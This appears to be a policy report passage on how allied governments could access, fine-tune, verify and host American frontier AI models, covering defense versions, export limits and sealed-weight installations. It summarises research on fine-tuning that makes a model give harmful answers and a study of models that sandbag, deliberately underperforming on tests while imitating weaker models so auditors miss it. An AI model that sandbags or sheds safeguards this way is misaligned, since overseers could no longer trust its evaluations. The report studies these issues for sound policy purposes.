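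Retrieval also suits an ally that worries about losing access, because it can connect the same archive to a different model. It can also correct a document and have the model use the new version at once. Woodward and Rogoyski count control over data among the forms of sovereignty that most states can achieve. The supplier still sees each passage that goes into a prompt, but not the whole archive.

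An ally should probably try prompting first, then retrieval, and fine-tune only where errors remain. Fine-tuning makes most sense for tasks that officials repeat millions of times, where shorter prompts save money, or for tasks whose outputs a program can reliably score.

### Weaker safeguards

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and further training can undo some of this, even when the customer means no harm. In a January 2026 *Nature* paper, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a narrow programming task. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 percent of selected unrelated questions, while the original gave almost none. They used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, so developers can't assume their checks will catch such a change.

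The researchers chose both the task and the questions, so the finding doesn't mean that every tuned model becomes dangerous. But a developer cannot easily predict which datasets will have side effects. After June 2026 it also has to consider how the US government would react. A way around Fable 5's filters prompted the licensing order that led Anthropic to withdraw the model, and a tuned model that refused less often would give officials a similar reason to act. The developer could keep separate filters around the tuned model, but those would also block some of the military or cyber work the ally wanted it for.

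Developers have other reasons to hesitate. A fine-tuned model ties customers to an old base model that the developer may want to retire to free up chips. If the ally wants looser safeguards for defense work, the developer may prefer to make that version itself and decide who gets it.

### What screening reveals to the supplier

Suppliers check for harm in three places: the training data, the finished model and its later use. Microsoft has screened training data for harmful content before training starts. If a customer pauses training, Microsoft runs safety evaluations before the customer can deploy the partly trained model. OpenAI's 2025 documentation listed 13 categories of harm that the company tested tuned models for, including propaganda and violence. A model that an ally trained to analyze enemy propaganda could fail such a test for legitimate reasons, and the ally would then have to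 explain its work to the supplier to get an exception.

Even without human review, fine-tuning puts more revealing data on a foreign company's machines than ordinary requests do. An intelligence service's training set pairs hundreds of questions with the answers the service considers correct, so anyone who read it could learn the service's sources, priorities and standards of proof. A reward function reveals how the service judges good work. Google can run reward functions in several ways, but always in its own cloud.

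In May 2026 Microsoft's standard training regions for GPT-4.1 were in Sweden and the United States, so a British ministry fine-tuning the model would have sent its data abroad. A cheaper option copies the data and the weights to wherever Microsoft has capacity. Google lets customers control the encryption keys for their tuning jobs and tuned models, but its computers still have to decrypt the data to train on it.

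Monitoring continues after training. An optional Google label, generally available since November 11, identifies each end user by an anonymized code. If one person breaks the rules, Google can act against that person instead of suspending the whole project. A ministry that used the labels would protect its other staff from a suspension, but it would also show Google how each official uses the model.

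### What the ally keeps after retirement

A tuned model usually lasts only as long as its base. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists October 23, 2026 as the removal date for tuned versions of GPT-4 and o4-mini, among others. OpenAI can give less notice than usual if it has safety or compliance concerns. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* promises access to that newer model only until June 9, 2027, a year after its launch. If Anthropic allowed an ally to tune such a model, and the ally spent four months preparing and testing its version, the ally could count on only eight months of use.

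The developer must also offer a successor that the customer can tune. In the forum thread *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a customer running a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro in April 2026 expected Google to shut it down on June 17 and had no tunable Gemini 3 model to move to. By July, Google's tuning instructions used Gemini 3.5 Flash as their example, but this solved only part of the problem because Flash is a smaller class of model than Pro. A right to fine-tune would need to cover each successor and give the ally time to tune it before the developer shuts down the old model.

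The ally does keep its training examples, reward functions and test questions, along with staff who know how to use them. It can reuse these with any model that permits tuning, including open-weight models. In February, AWS began offering reinforcement fine-tuning for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models and the Chinese Qwen models. Because small jobs cost so little, an ally could run each one twice, first on the supplier's model and then on an open-weight fallback on its own machines. The fallback would probably be weaker, but it would be ready if the supplier withdrew its model.

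## Classified and defense-tuned versions

An ally that cannot tune a frontier model itself could ask for one the developer has already adapted for military and intelligence work. The developer can train or instruct the model differently, loosen the rules on what customers may do with it, and install it on a network cleared for secret material.

A 2025 incident at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention showed why a government might need such a version. Anthropic's ordinary commercial model refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government and other companies to fix the problem, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Health officials have good reasons to ask about deadly diseases, as military analysts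 do to ask about bombs, but a model built for the public cannot easily tell them from people who mean harm.

### Claude Gov

Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025, three months after the Pentagon began using it. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* describes models exclusively for American agencies that work in classified environments. Anthropic says the models refuse less often when handling classified material and better understand intelligence and defense documents, important languages and dialects, and cybersecurity data, but the announcement gave no test scores. The models can run on top-secret systems, according to an unnamed source in Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025).

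The court order gives a fuller account of how Claude Gov differs from the commercial product:

| | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov at the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Detects harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene | Records a risk score for each prompt, which Anthropic cannot see, and cannot intervene |
| Usage policy | Standard restrictions | Permits foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection |
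| Remaining bans | Many | Mass surveillance of Americans; lethal autonomous warfare |

The two remaining bans exist only in the contract. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts or block a forbidden use, so it relies on the Pentagon to comply.

Anthropic delivers a copy of Claude to the Pentagon or a main contractor and has no further role in installing it. The software company Palantir has built Claude into tools on classified networks, as Anthropic described in 2025. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before anyone may use it in operations, so users on secret networks probably get it later than the public does.

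An ally with the same arrangement would get a model better suited to its work. It could also keep its usage confidential from the developer, which ordinary API access does not allow.

### OpenAI and the secret clouds

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Gov in January 2025 for American agencies to run in their own Microsoft cloud accounts. Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the Pentagon approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work on August 31, 2026, after months of security testing.

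Six months earlier, OpenAI had agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. It accepted a clause allowing use for all lawful purposes, but said it would deploy only through the cloud, keep its own safeguards running and involve cleared OpenAI staff. That leaves OpenAI with more technical control than Anthropic has over Claude Gov. In a leaked memo to employees, Amodei called the agreed safeguards "safety theater."

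*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of documents on the Pentagon's 2025 deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. All four agreements have an information-sharing clause that sets up a two-way exchange of data. An ally that wanted to keep its work from the developer would have to check what such a clause covered, even if the model ran on a secret network.

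Microsoft and Amazon supply much of the hardware. In 2024 Microsoft installed GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies in a top-secret cloud with no internet connection. By April 2025 it had approval to offer OpenAI's models at every level of US classification. Palantir has offered Claude at the secret level since November 2024, in an environment that Amazon hosts. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the cloud company CoreWeave and the defense contractor Leidos would also run AI computing inside data centers accredited for intelligence work.

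### What an ally would need

If the British Ministry of Defence wanted a model like Claude Gov on its own secret network, the developer would have to agree to sell it and Washington would have to agree to its release. If the model had been trained on classified US information, US officials would also have to apply the national disclosure policy, judging whether the release would benefit the United States and whether the recipient would protect the information. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, July 2026) notes that Washington already makes this kind of choice about cyber models.

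The next step is export licensing. The State Department controls military goods and technical data under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Commerce Department controls goods and technology with both civilian and military uses under the Export Administration Regulations, which it used against Anthropic in June. A general-purpose model with looser usage rules would probably fall under Commerce, if it needed a license at all. A model classified by the US government would fall under ITAR, because the US Munitions List covers classified articles even if they aren't listed elsewhere on it.

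A license for the model might not cover its answers. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that both sets of rules depend on what information is for, so instructions for building a missile guidance system are controlled whether an engineer or a model wrote them. To test this, the Law Reform Institute worked with an arms-export specialist to put plain questions to models from four American developers. Every model produced information that would probably count as ITAR technical data in at least one weapons category. The testers did not check the information by building anything.

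Export-control rules exempt information that is already public, but the exemption may not cover a model's answers, which can combine scattered public facts into something new and go to one user rather than to the public. According to Just Security, the developer is usually the exporter. Civil penalties do not depend on intent, so a developer could be liable even if a user tricked the model. The risk is greater for a defense version, which is meant to answer military questions that the public model refuses. Before selling one abroad, a careful developer would want a license that covers the model's answers as well as the model itself.

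The developer's engineers would also need clearances to work on the ally's secret systems, which take time to get. The Pentagon spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before clearing it to support top-secret projects. British security officials would then have to approve the network and the model on it, since American approval does not bind them. If the model contained American secrets, Washington would want to approve the network too. Some allies are already building places to run such models. In 2024 Australia hired Amazon to build a top-secret cloud for its defense and intelligence agencies for at least A$2 billion.

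Finally, the two governments would need rules on prompts and answers. US officials might be able to read British prompts on an American-run network, but not on a British one. Even on a British network, they might limit what Britain did with the answers. If a model had been trained on American intelligence reports, for example, Britain might need permission to show the model's answers to France.

Existing agreements cover some of these steps. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share intelligence as the Five Eyes. Pillar II of AUKUS, a defense pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, covers advanced technologies, including AI.

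| Step | Five Eyes and related security agreements | AUKUS Pillar II |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to release a model | Cover intelligence, with no right to a company's product | Names AI as an area of cooperation, with no right to a particular model |
| Export license | Not covered | Since 2024, approved users in the three countries can exchange many ITAR items without one |
| Clearances | Partners can confirm one another's clearances | Relies on the same kind of checks |
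| Network approval | Partners share some secret networks, but a new system still needs approval | Not covered |
| Prompts and answers | Rules on marking intelligence and passing it on | Limits on passing controlled items to others |

Britain and Australia could therefore move faster than most allies once Washington and a developer agreed to supply a model. Neither agreement obliges Washington or the developer to supply one.

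### What allies have received

NATO offers the clearest example of allied access. Tucker (2026) reports in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* that OpenAI gave the alliance its most advanced cybersecurity AI, and that in November NATO operators built and deployed AI agents in an exercise with the company's help. This goes further than letting testers examine a model, because the operators used it for their own work. But the exercise does not show that NATO has a version for its secret networks, or that it can keep the model if Washington objects.

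In 2025 NATO also bought a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the American military uses to combine battlefield data. Maven can include language models, so an ally may receive frontier AI as part of a larger defense product. The ally would then need to know which model the contractor used and who could replace it.

It is harder to tell what Britain and Australia have. Anthropic's 2025 terms exclude both from Claude Gov, but intelligence agencies rarely announce what runs on their secret networks, so either country might have something similar that isn't public.

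### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform for military staff, and told Anthropic to replace its usage restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened to either designate the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services if it refused. Amodei refused. On February 27, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, allowing up to six months for those that needed a transition. Hegseth then barred the military's contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, and the formal supply chain risk designation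 followed in early March.

The Pentagon argued that a company should not have a veto over military operations. In a memo supporting the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. He later said that Anthropic had suggested the Pentagon call for approval whenever it needed an exception to the two bans. That suggestion would have worried most defense ministries, because an army cannot sensibly wait for a company's permission during a battle. Michael also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation.

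Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote existing surveillance law. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the operation and offered to help it move to another supplier.

The evidence that Anthropic might sabotage a model already in use is weak. The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a deployed copy. On March 4, a day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, and agencies were soon discussing how to use Mythos. The Pentagon's concern about future models is more reasonable, because the developer decides how each new model will behave.

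### The legal position in December 2026

The Pentagon used two laws against Anthropic, and two courts have reached opposite results. On August 27 the California court ruled for the company under a procurement law that defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process. It also ruled that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Axios expected the government to appeal.

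On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld a separate exclusion by two votes to one, relying on a 2018 law that covers manipulation by "any person." The majority thought Anthropic's good intentions did not matter because the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). They reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behavior in each new version and that the Pentagon could not keep using an old one forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law required deception or intent to subvert, and that a company which openly enforced its contract terms had shown neither.

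The ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary nearly unchecked power over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

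### How the dispute would reach an ally

An ally using Claude through an American defense contractor could have lost access in February despite having no part in the dispute. Hegseth's order, as written, covered every company that did business with the US military, including large British firms such as BAE Systems. A contractor forced to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic would almost certainly have chosen the Pentagon. The California court temporarily blocked that broad ban on March 26 and ruled it unlawful in August, but a contractor could have dropped Claude within days of the order.

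The narrower exclusion that survived could also affect allies. If the Pentagon removes Claude from a system that American and British officers share, the British officers lose it too. If a developer loses its American defense business, it may stop making a defense version, because one ally's orders might not justify the cost. An ally with a copy on its own network could keep running it, but might never get a newer version.

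American agencies can also lose access. Parts of the National Security Agency reportedly lost access to Mythos 5 in June after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

An ally would also inherit contract terms written for the United States. Anthropic's surveillance ban protects Americans, so a British version would need its own clause to protect British residents. A contract that allowed "all lawful uses" would have to name which country's law applied and who could interpret it, because a use may be legal in Britain and illegal in the United States, or the reverse.

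RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that BAE Systems, Babcock, Thales UK and others have announced that they will help design an alternative, a "fully sovereign frontier AI model" for Britain. If Britain promised not to train frontier models, it might have to abandon that project and become more vulnerable to the next dispute in Washington.

### Reduced versions for export

Washington might also let allies have a weaker version than the one American agencies use. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that different countries will receive different capabilities from the same American systems. Something similar happened in September, when foreign customers could buy the more restricted Fable 5.1 but not Mythos 5.1.

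A developer could limit what a model can do by adding filters, removing tools, shortening its reasoning time, or training it to avoid certain subjects. It could also supply an older or smaller model. The developer could easily remove filters and time limits if relations improved or a war began, but removing them would not give a smaller model the abilities it lacks.

There is a reasonable case for giving allies a reduced model. An ally may have weaker security, and a thief would get less from a reduced model. Washington might also approve a reduced version when it would otherwise approve nothing. Many military tasks, such as translating documents or planning deliveries, do not need the best hacking abilities. However, the ally risks planning around abilities its version lacks, especially in joint operations where American forces assume that both sides have the same tools.

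The United States tried something similar with encryption in the 1990s, when its export rules led software companies to sell foreign customers products with 40-bit keys, while Americans could use 128-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke one in eight days using borrowed computers. Some software still supported the weak keys two decades later, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could exploit this support against American websites too.

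Foreign buyers of that software could look up the key length. No single number shows how much a supplier has removed from a language model, and a hosted model can change after purchase. Chicago Policy Review contrasts this with fighter aircraft, whose abilities are largely fixed on delivery. It proposes that Washington tell allies what determines their level of access, when it may restrict that access and how it will protect them from a sudden cutoff. In return, allies would accept common security standards and limits on passing the technology on.

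### Checking that two versions match

An ally could start by giving its version and the American one the same test. Suppose each model answers 1,000 questions drawn at random from the same large pool, and both are right about 80 percent of the time. Their scores could differ by 3.5 percentage points through chance alone. Reducing that margin to one point would take about 12,000 questions per model.

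A test like this can reveal a generally weaker model, but it can miss one weakened only in a narrow area. If the supplier had weakened the answers to one in every 1,000 questions the ally might ask, a random test of 1,000 questions would miss all of them 37 percent of the time. With 3,000 questions, the chance of missing them all falls to 5 percent. An ally that suspected a gap in a particular subject, such as attacks on air-defense networks, would do better to test that subject directly.

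Comparing the full range of two systems' answers is more sensitive than comparing their scores. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin repeatedly sent the same prompts to 31 commercial services running Meta's open-weight Llama models. They compared the answers statistically with those from Meta's original weights and found that 11 services behaved differently. The method can show that two systems differ, but not whether the difference is deliberate or matters for the customer's work.

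Those researchers could download the original model, whereas an ally would need access to the version American agencies use. Washington could run the prompts and send back the answers, but the ally would have to trust that the answers came from that version. British officers already work inside some American agencies, and letting them enter the prompts themselves would be more convincing.

If the ally cannot make that comparison, it can only look for signs that its model is hiding abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, many of them at AISI, one team trained models, some of which deliberately performed badly on tests, and a second team could not reliably identify those. Ordinary questioning failed because the underperforming models imitated weaker models well. Training a model on a single correct example restored its full performance, but sometimes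 also improved honest models. The ally would need fine-tuning rights to try this, and it would still learn nothing about abilities that were missing because the supplier had sent a smaller model.

If both governments hold the weights, they can compare cryptographic fingerprints, short codes that software calculates from each file. Matching codes show that the files are identical, provided each side reports its code honestly. The governments would have to compare instructions, filters, tools and reasoning limits separately, because the codes don't cover them. An ally that uses a hosted version would need to repeat its tests regularly, because the supplier could change the model at any time.

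## Running a supplier's model on the ally's own premises

A model running on the ally's own computers, unlike a hosted one, stays the same until somebody installs a new version. The ally's prompts can stay in the building, and its officials do not compete with other customers for the machines. How well this protects the ally in a dispute depends on who controls the machines and who controls the key that decrypts the model. Vendors use "sovereign" for arrangements that differ on both points.

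### Four arrangements called sovereign

In the loosest arrangement, a foreign company builds and runs a data center on the ally's soil. Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg, Germany, in January 2026. It is separate from Amazon's other data centers, and EU residents staff it. 최 (2026) reports in *AWS, 유럽 소버린 클라우드에 구글 '젬마4' 정식 제공* that customers there can use Gemma 4, a family of open-weight Google models, and that Amazon processes every Gemma request in Germany.

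The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities demand data that an American company controls, wherever the company stores it, including in Germany. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that the company could not rule out handing over French data in response to such a demand. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) distinguishes data localization, which only requires local storage, from data sovereignty, which also requires control over the infrastructure and the law that governs it.

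Local data centers would not have preserved access to Fable 5 in June 2026 either. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the order bound Anthropic rather than the cloud companies that offered its models, so customers of those companies lost access at the same time.

An ally can instead use a locally owned operator that runs foreign software. S3NS, a French company controlled by the defense firm Thales, sells a cloud built on Google's technology. According to Google Cloud, it has France's SecNumCloud security qualification, which limits non-European shareholders to 24 percent each and 39 percent together. Google Cloud also says that in this kind of cloud, vetted local staff do everything from hardware repairs to customer support, and the local partner must approve any data or updates that enter or leave. A US order would not bind S3NS directly, but it could stop Google from sending updates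 or new models.

In a connected private installation, the ally buys the machines and keeps them in its own building, while the supplier manages the model's software over the internet. An air-gapped installation has no outside connection. Google sells both. It also supplies the hardware for the air-gapped version (Sambi, 2026, *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*). Google, a trusted partner or both can operate this version, and the customer can set citizenship and security clearance requirements for the operators (Google Cloud, *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*). According to DataCentreNews, Google says it cannot shut this version down remotely.

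The table compares the four for a closed model from an American developer. The entries on who can read the weights are partly inferences, because that depends on how the supplier has protected them.

| Arrangement | Who owns the machines | Who administers them | Who can read the weights | Whose law reaches the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign company's data center | The foreign company | Its own staff, who may be local residents | The developer and possibly the cloud company | Local law and, through the parent company, US law |
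| Locally owned operator | The operator | The operator's staff | The developer, and the operator too if the weights are not encrypted | Local law, although US law still binds the software supplier |
| Connected private installation | The ally | The ally runs the hardware and the supplier manages the software | Only the developer, if the protection holds | Local law for the ally and US law for the supplier |
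| Air-gapped installation | The ally or the supplier, depending on the contract | The supplier, a local partner or both | Only the developer, if the weights are encrypted and the protection holds | Local law, plus US law if an American company operates it |

### How a supplier can install weights without handing them over

A developer that puts its weights in a foreign building wants the ally to be able to run the model but not copy it. It can encrypt the weights so that only a particular protected part of a particular machine can read them. The process has five steps:

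1. The developer encrypts the weights with a secret key and delivers only the encrypted file. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so nobody can find it by guessing.
2. The ally's server sets up a protected area of memory. The processor encrypts what is stored there, so even the server's administrators cannot read it.
3. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the software running in that area and signs it with a private key built into the chip. The signed report includes a random number that the developer has just sent, so nobody can reuse an old report.
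4. The developer checks the signature against the chip maker's records and the fingerprint against its list of approved software. If both match, it sends the decryption key in a form that only that protected area can open.
5. The processor decrypts the weights inside the protected memory, and the model starts answering requests.

Steps three and four are called attestation. Most of the arithmetic happens on AI chips rather than the main processor, so those chips need protection too. Nvidia has built this protection into its data-center chips since the H100.

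Attestation can also protect the ally. Google Cloud describes software that checks the server in the same way before sending a prompt, and encrypts the prompt so that only the approved server can read it. A ministry could use this to hide its prompts from a contractor that operates the machines.

The developer can also set the key to expire, so that the protected software deletes it after an hour, a month or a year unless the developer renews it. If the power fails, the decrypted weights disappear from memory. *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) describes a version of Gemini that vanishes this way when the server is unplugged. Restarting the model requires either a new key from the developer or a stored key that only the machine's protected hardware can use.

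### Warning time and the license period

According to Google Cloud, the server in Google's connected version must stay in constant contact with Google for attestation. If it loses contact for more than 30 minutes in a row, the protected machines shut down until contact resumes. The customer also needs a subscription to an Intel service used in the check. An ally could therefore lose the model because of an American order, a fault at Intel or, perhaps most likely in wartime, a damaged internet cable.

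An air-gapped machine cannot check in with the developer, so any time limit has to be in the license that came with it. A technician or courier brings a new license before the old one expires. The protected hardware must keep its own reliable time, or the ally could extend the license by setting the clock back.

The license period is the longest warning an ally can get, but the guaranteed warning may be much shorter. If a license lasts *L* months and the developer replaces it every *R* months, an ally that is refused a renewal still has *L* − *R* months left. A twelve-month license replaced once a year guarantees no warning, because the refusal could come on the day the old license runs out. If the developer replaces the same license every three months, the ally always has at least nine months left.

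A countdown that starts when the connection ends avoids this problem. Google Cloud's *Delivering a secure, open, and sovereign digital world* promises something like this for Google Cloud Dedicated, the product behind S3NS. If the connection to Google ends, the local partner switches to new encryption keys and can keep operating for up to twelve months. Google says it designed the system so that Google cannot shut down customers' work remotely. The promise covers the cloud as a whole, so an AI model running on it could still have a shorter license.

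Long licenses also create a risk for the supplier. If the ally misuses the model, or someone finds a dangerous flaw in it, the developer cannot shut the model down or force an update until the license expires. A supplier worried about this will want a shorter license than an ally worried that Washington might cut off its access.

Broken hardware can end the warning period early. Meta recorded about 220 faults in the chips or their memory during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. At that rate, 64 chips would have about six faults a year. Some would need only a restart, and answering requests may strain chips less than training does. Still, an ally expecting to run for a year without American support should keep spare parts. The supplier would have to approve the spares in advance, since a replacement chip also has to pass attestation.

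### The limits of protected hardware

Protected hardware works best against a dishonest administrator or a thief who steals a disk. It is weaker against a government that keeps the machine in its own building for years and employs experts in taking chips apart. In 2025, several university teams showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat the protection on widely used processors, in some cases with cheap equipment. Chip makers generally do not promise that their products will withstand such attacks.

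Software flaws are another weakness. When researchers find one, a connected machine can get a patch within hours, and the developer can withhold the key until the ally installs the patch, but an air-gapped machine may stay vulnerable until the next visit.

Even perfectly secure hardware would not prevent distillation, in which the ally trains its own model on the answers of the supplier's model. The supplier can watch for unusual volumes of requests through an API, but it cannot see what happens on an air-gapped machine. Google's pricing would not discourage distillation either. Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* describes a single license per server with unlimited use, rather than a charge per token.

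The ally has to trust the hardware too. Attestation shows that the machine is running the approved software, but not that the software is harmless. If the developer does not let the ally inspect the software, the ally cannot rule out a hidden way to switch the model off. The air gap at least prevents hidden software from sending secrets over the internet.

Sealed weights best suit an ally that the supplier already mostly trusts. They make theft slow, expensive and embarrassing if discovered. That may be enough between the US and the UK, but a developer would be unwise to rely on sealed weights if it expected the ally to try to steal the model.

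### How large an installation an ally needs

Developers of closed frontier models do not usually publish the models' sizes, so Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a useful stand-in. Its 2.8 trillion weights would take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits (half a byte) each. The actual file is larger, about 1.56 terabytes according to AMD (2026), probably because some parts need more precision.

The chips also need memory for the text they are processing. Yotta Labs (2026), which rents out AI computing, suggests planning for at least 2 terabytes of memory in total. The eight H200s in Google's connected server have 141 gigabytes each, or about 1.1 terabytes together, so they could not hold Kimi K3. AMD ran the model on a single server with eight of its MI355X chips, which have twice as much memory.

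The cloud company Hyperstack reports that Moonshot recommends running the model on at least 64 chips with very fast connections between them. For each token, the model uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, but it uses different weights for different tokens. With 64 chips, each chip can hold a small share of the model and process many users' tokens together. Eight chips can run the model, but they serve far fewer people.

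Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a 100,000-chip cluster at $3 billion to $5 billion and its power needs at 130 to 180 megawatts. At the same rates, 64 chips would cost $1.9 million to $3.2 million and need 83 to 115 kilowatts, though a small buyer would probably pay more per chip. Running them at 115 kilowatts all year would use about a million kilowatt-hours, which would cost $250,000 at 25 cents each. The chips would fit in a large room, but chips packed closely together usually need liquid cooling, which ordinary government server rooms may lack.

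The number of people the system can serve depends on how much each person uses the model. At two operations per weight, each token takes about 2.1 × 10¹¹ operations. If each chip achieves 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, as in the earlier calculation for API capacity, 64 chips can process about 92,000 tokens a second, or 2.7 billion in an eight-hour day.

| Type of use | Tokens per person per working day | People served by 64 chips |
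|---|---|---|
| A few short questions | 10,000 | 270,000 |
| Regular work with documents | 200,000 | 13,000 |
| Programming with AI agents | 10 million | 270 |

These figures assume steady demand, and peaks would require more chips. But the estimate is based on H100s, and the newest chips are more than twice as fast.

Serving all 500,000 officials from the earlier example, at 200,000 tokens a day each, would take about 2,400 chips. They would cost $72 million to $120 million and need 3 to 4 megawatts. The cost fits Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate that a state can run its own AI services for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. The earlier example needed 10,000 chips because its model used more than four times as many weights per token.

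Owning the machines may save money, but only if they are kept busy. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3 through its API. If a tenth of the tokens were output, buying the equivalent of 64 chips' full daily capacity through the API would cost about $2.8 million over 250 working days, roughly the price of the chips. A busy installation could therefore pay for itself in little more than a year, not counting staff and electricity. If it were often idle, the API would be cheaper, and Yotta Labs thinks this is the usual case. The main reasons for an ally to own the machines are confidentiality and warning time.

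### Contracts that allies have signed

The British Ministry of Defence signed a £400 million contract with Google Cloud in September 2025. NATO's Communications and Information Agency signed one that November, which the parties described only as worth millions of dollars, for a NATO center in Poland that studies lessons of the war in Ukraine. Google Cloud lists both organizations as customers for its air-gapped product, along with the German armed forces, the US Air Force and government agencies in Singapore. The German forces' technology provider, BWI, announced its deal in May 2025 and planned two physically separate installations by the end of 2027.

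These contracts cover entire clouds, with storage, databases and office software as well as AI. They show that allied militaries will accept Google's air-gapped machines and that the US government has not prevented their sale. They don't show how much of the money pays for Gemini or how large a model each customer can run. The buyers also haven't published how long Gemini would work if Google stopped renewing the license. Google Cloud designed the racks to stay disconnected permanently, but that doesn't guarantee a permanent license for every model on them.

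In September 2025 OpenAI and the German software company SAP announced OpenAI for Germany, a service for public employees due to start in 2026. It would run on Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary that uses Microsoft's Azure technology in German data centers. SAP planned to expand Delos to 4,000 AI chips. The companies did not announce a contract value.

In the German service, a locally owned operator runs foreign software on machines outside the government's own buildings. The announcement emphasized data sovereignty, security and legal standards, which Delos could meet while still depending on OpenAI for the model. If Washington ordered OpenAI to stop supplying Delos, the effect would depend on whether Delos had a usable copy of the weights and how long its license lasted.

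Smaller buyers can rent a private installation. In April 2026, Cirrascale, an American company that rents out AI computing, began offering Gemini on dedicated machines in its own data centers (Cirrascale, 2026). Because an American company still has the machines, this is little better than an ordinary cloud contract for an ally worried about the US government.

### Which closed models are available

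Gemini appears to be the only closed model that a leading American developer sells publicly for use on customers' own premises. Google began offering it for air-gapped systems in August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). TechTarget noted that year that Microsoft's service for OpenAI models had no on-premises version. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada also sell private installations, but their models rank below the best American and Chinese ones.

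OpenAI and Anthropic have made exceptions for the US government. Anthropic did so with Claude Gov, and in January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Both companies can evidently put their models on other people's machines, but neither is publicly known to have done so for a foreign government.

Google's on-premises customers get new models later than its cloud customers do. The hosted version of Gemini 3.5 Flash came out on May 19, 2026, according to TestingCatalog. The air-gapped version became generally available more than five months later, at the end of October (Lagonsin, 2026, *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud*). The delay for Gemini 2.5, in 2025, was about ten weeks, so the gap grew between the two releases, though two are too few to establish a trend.

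Customers also get smaller models. Google offered both Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro for air-gapped systems in 2025, but its 2026 announcements name only Flash models. By the time the air-gapped version of 3.5 Flash arrived, Google had announced Gemini 4 Argon for hosted customers. Another large model, Gemini 4 Neon, followed on November 18. Larger models need more machines, and Google may be more cautious about letting its best weights leave its own buildings.

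The connected version was further behind in mid-2026, so a connection to Google evidently does not guarantee a newer model. In April, Google offered its latest Flash models to connected customers as a preview on newer Nvidia chips. But in June, the documentation for the H200 server still listed only Gemini 2.5 Flash, a year after that model's hosted release.

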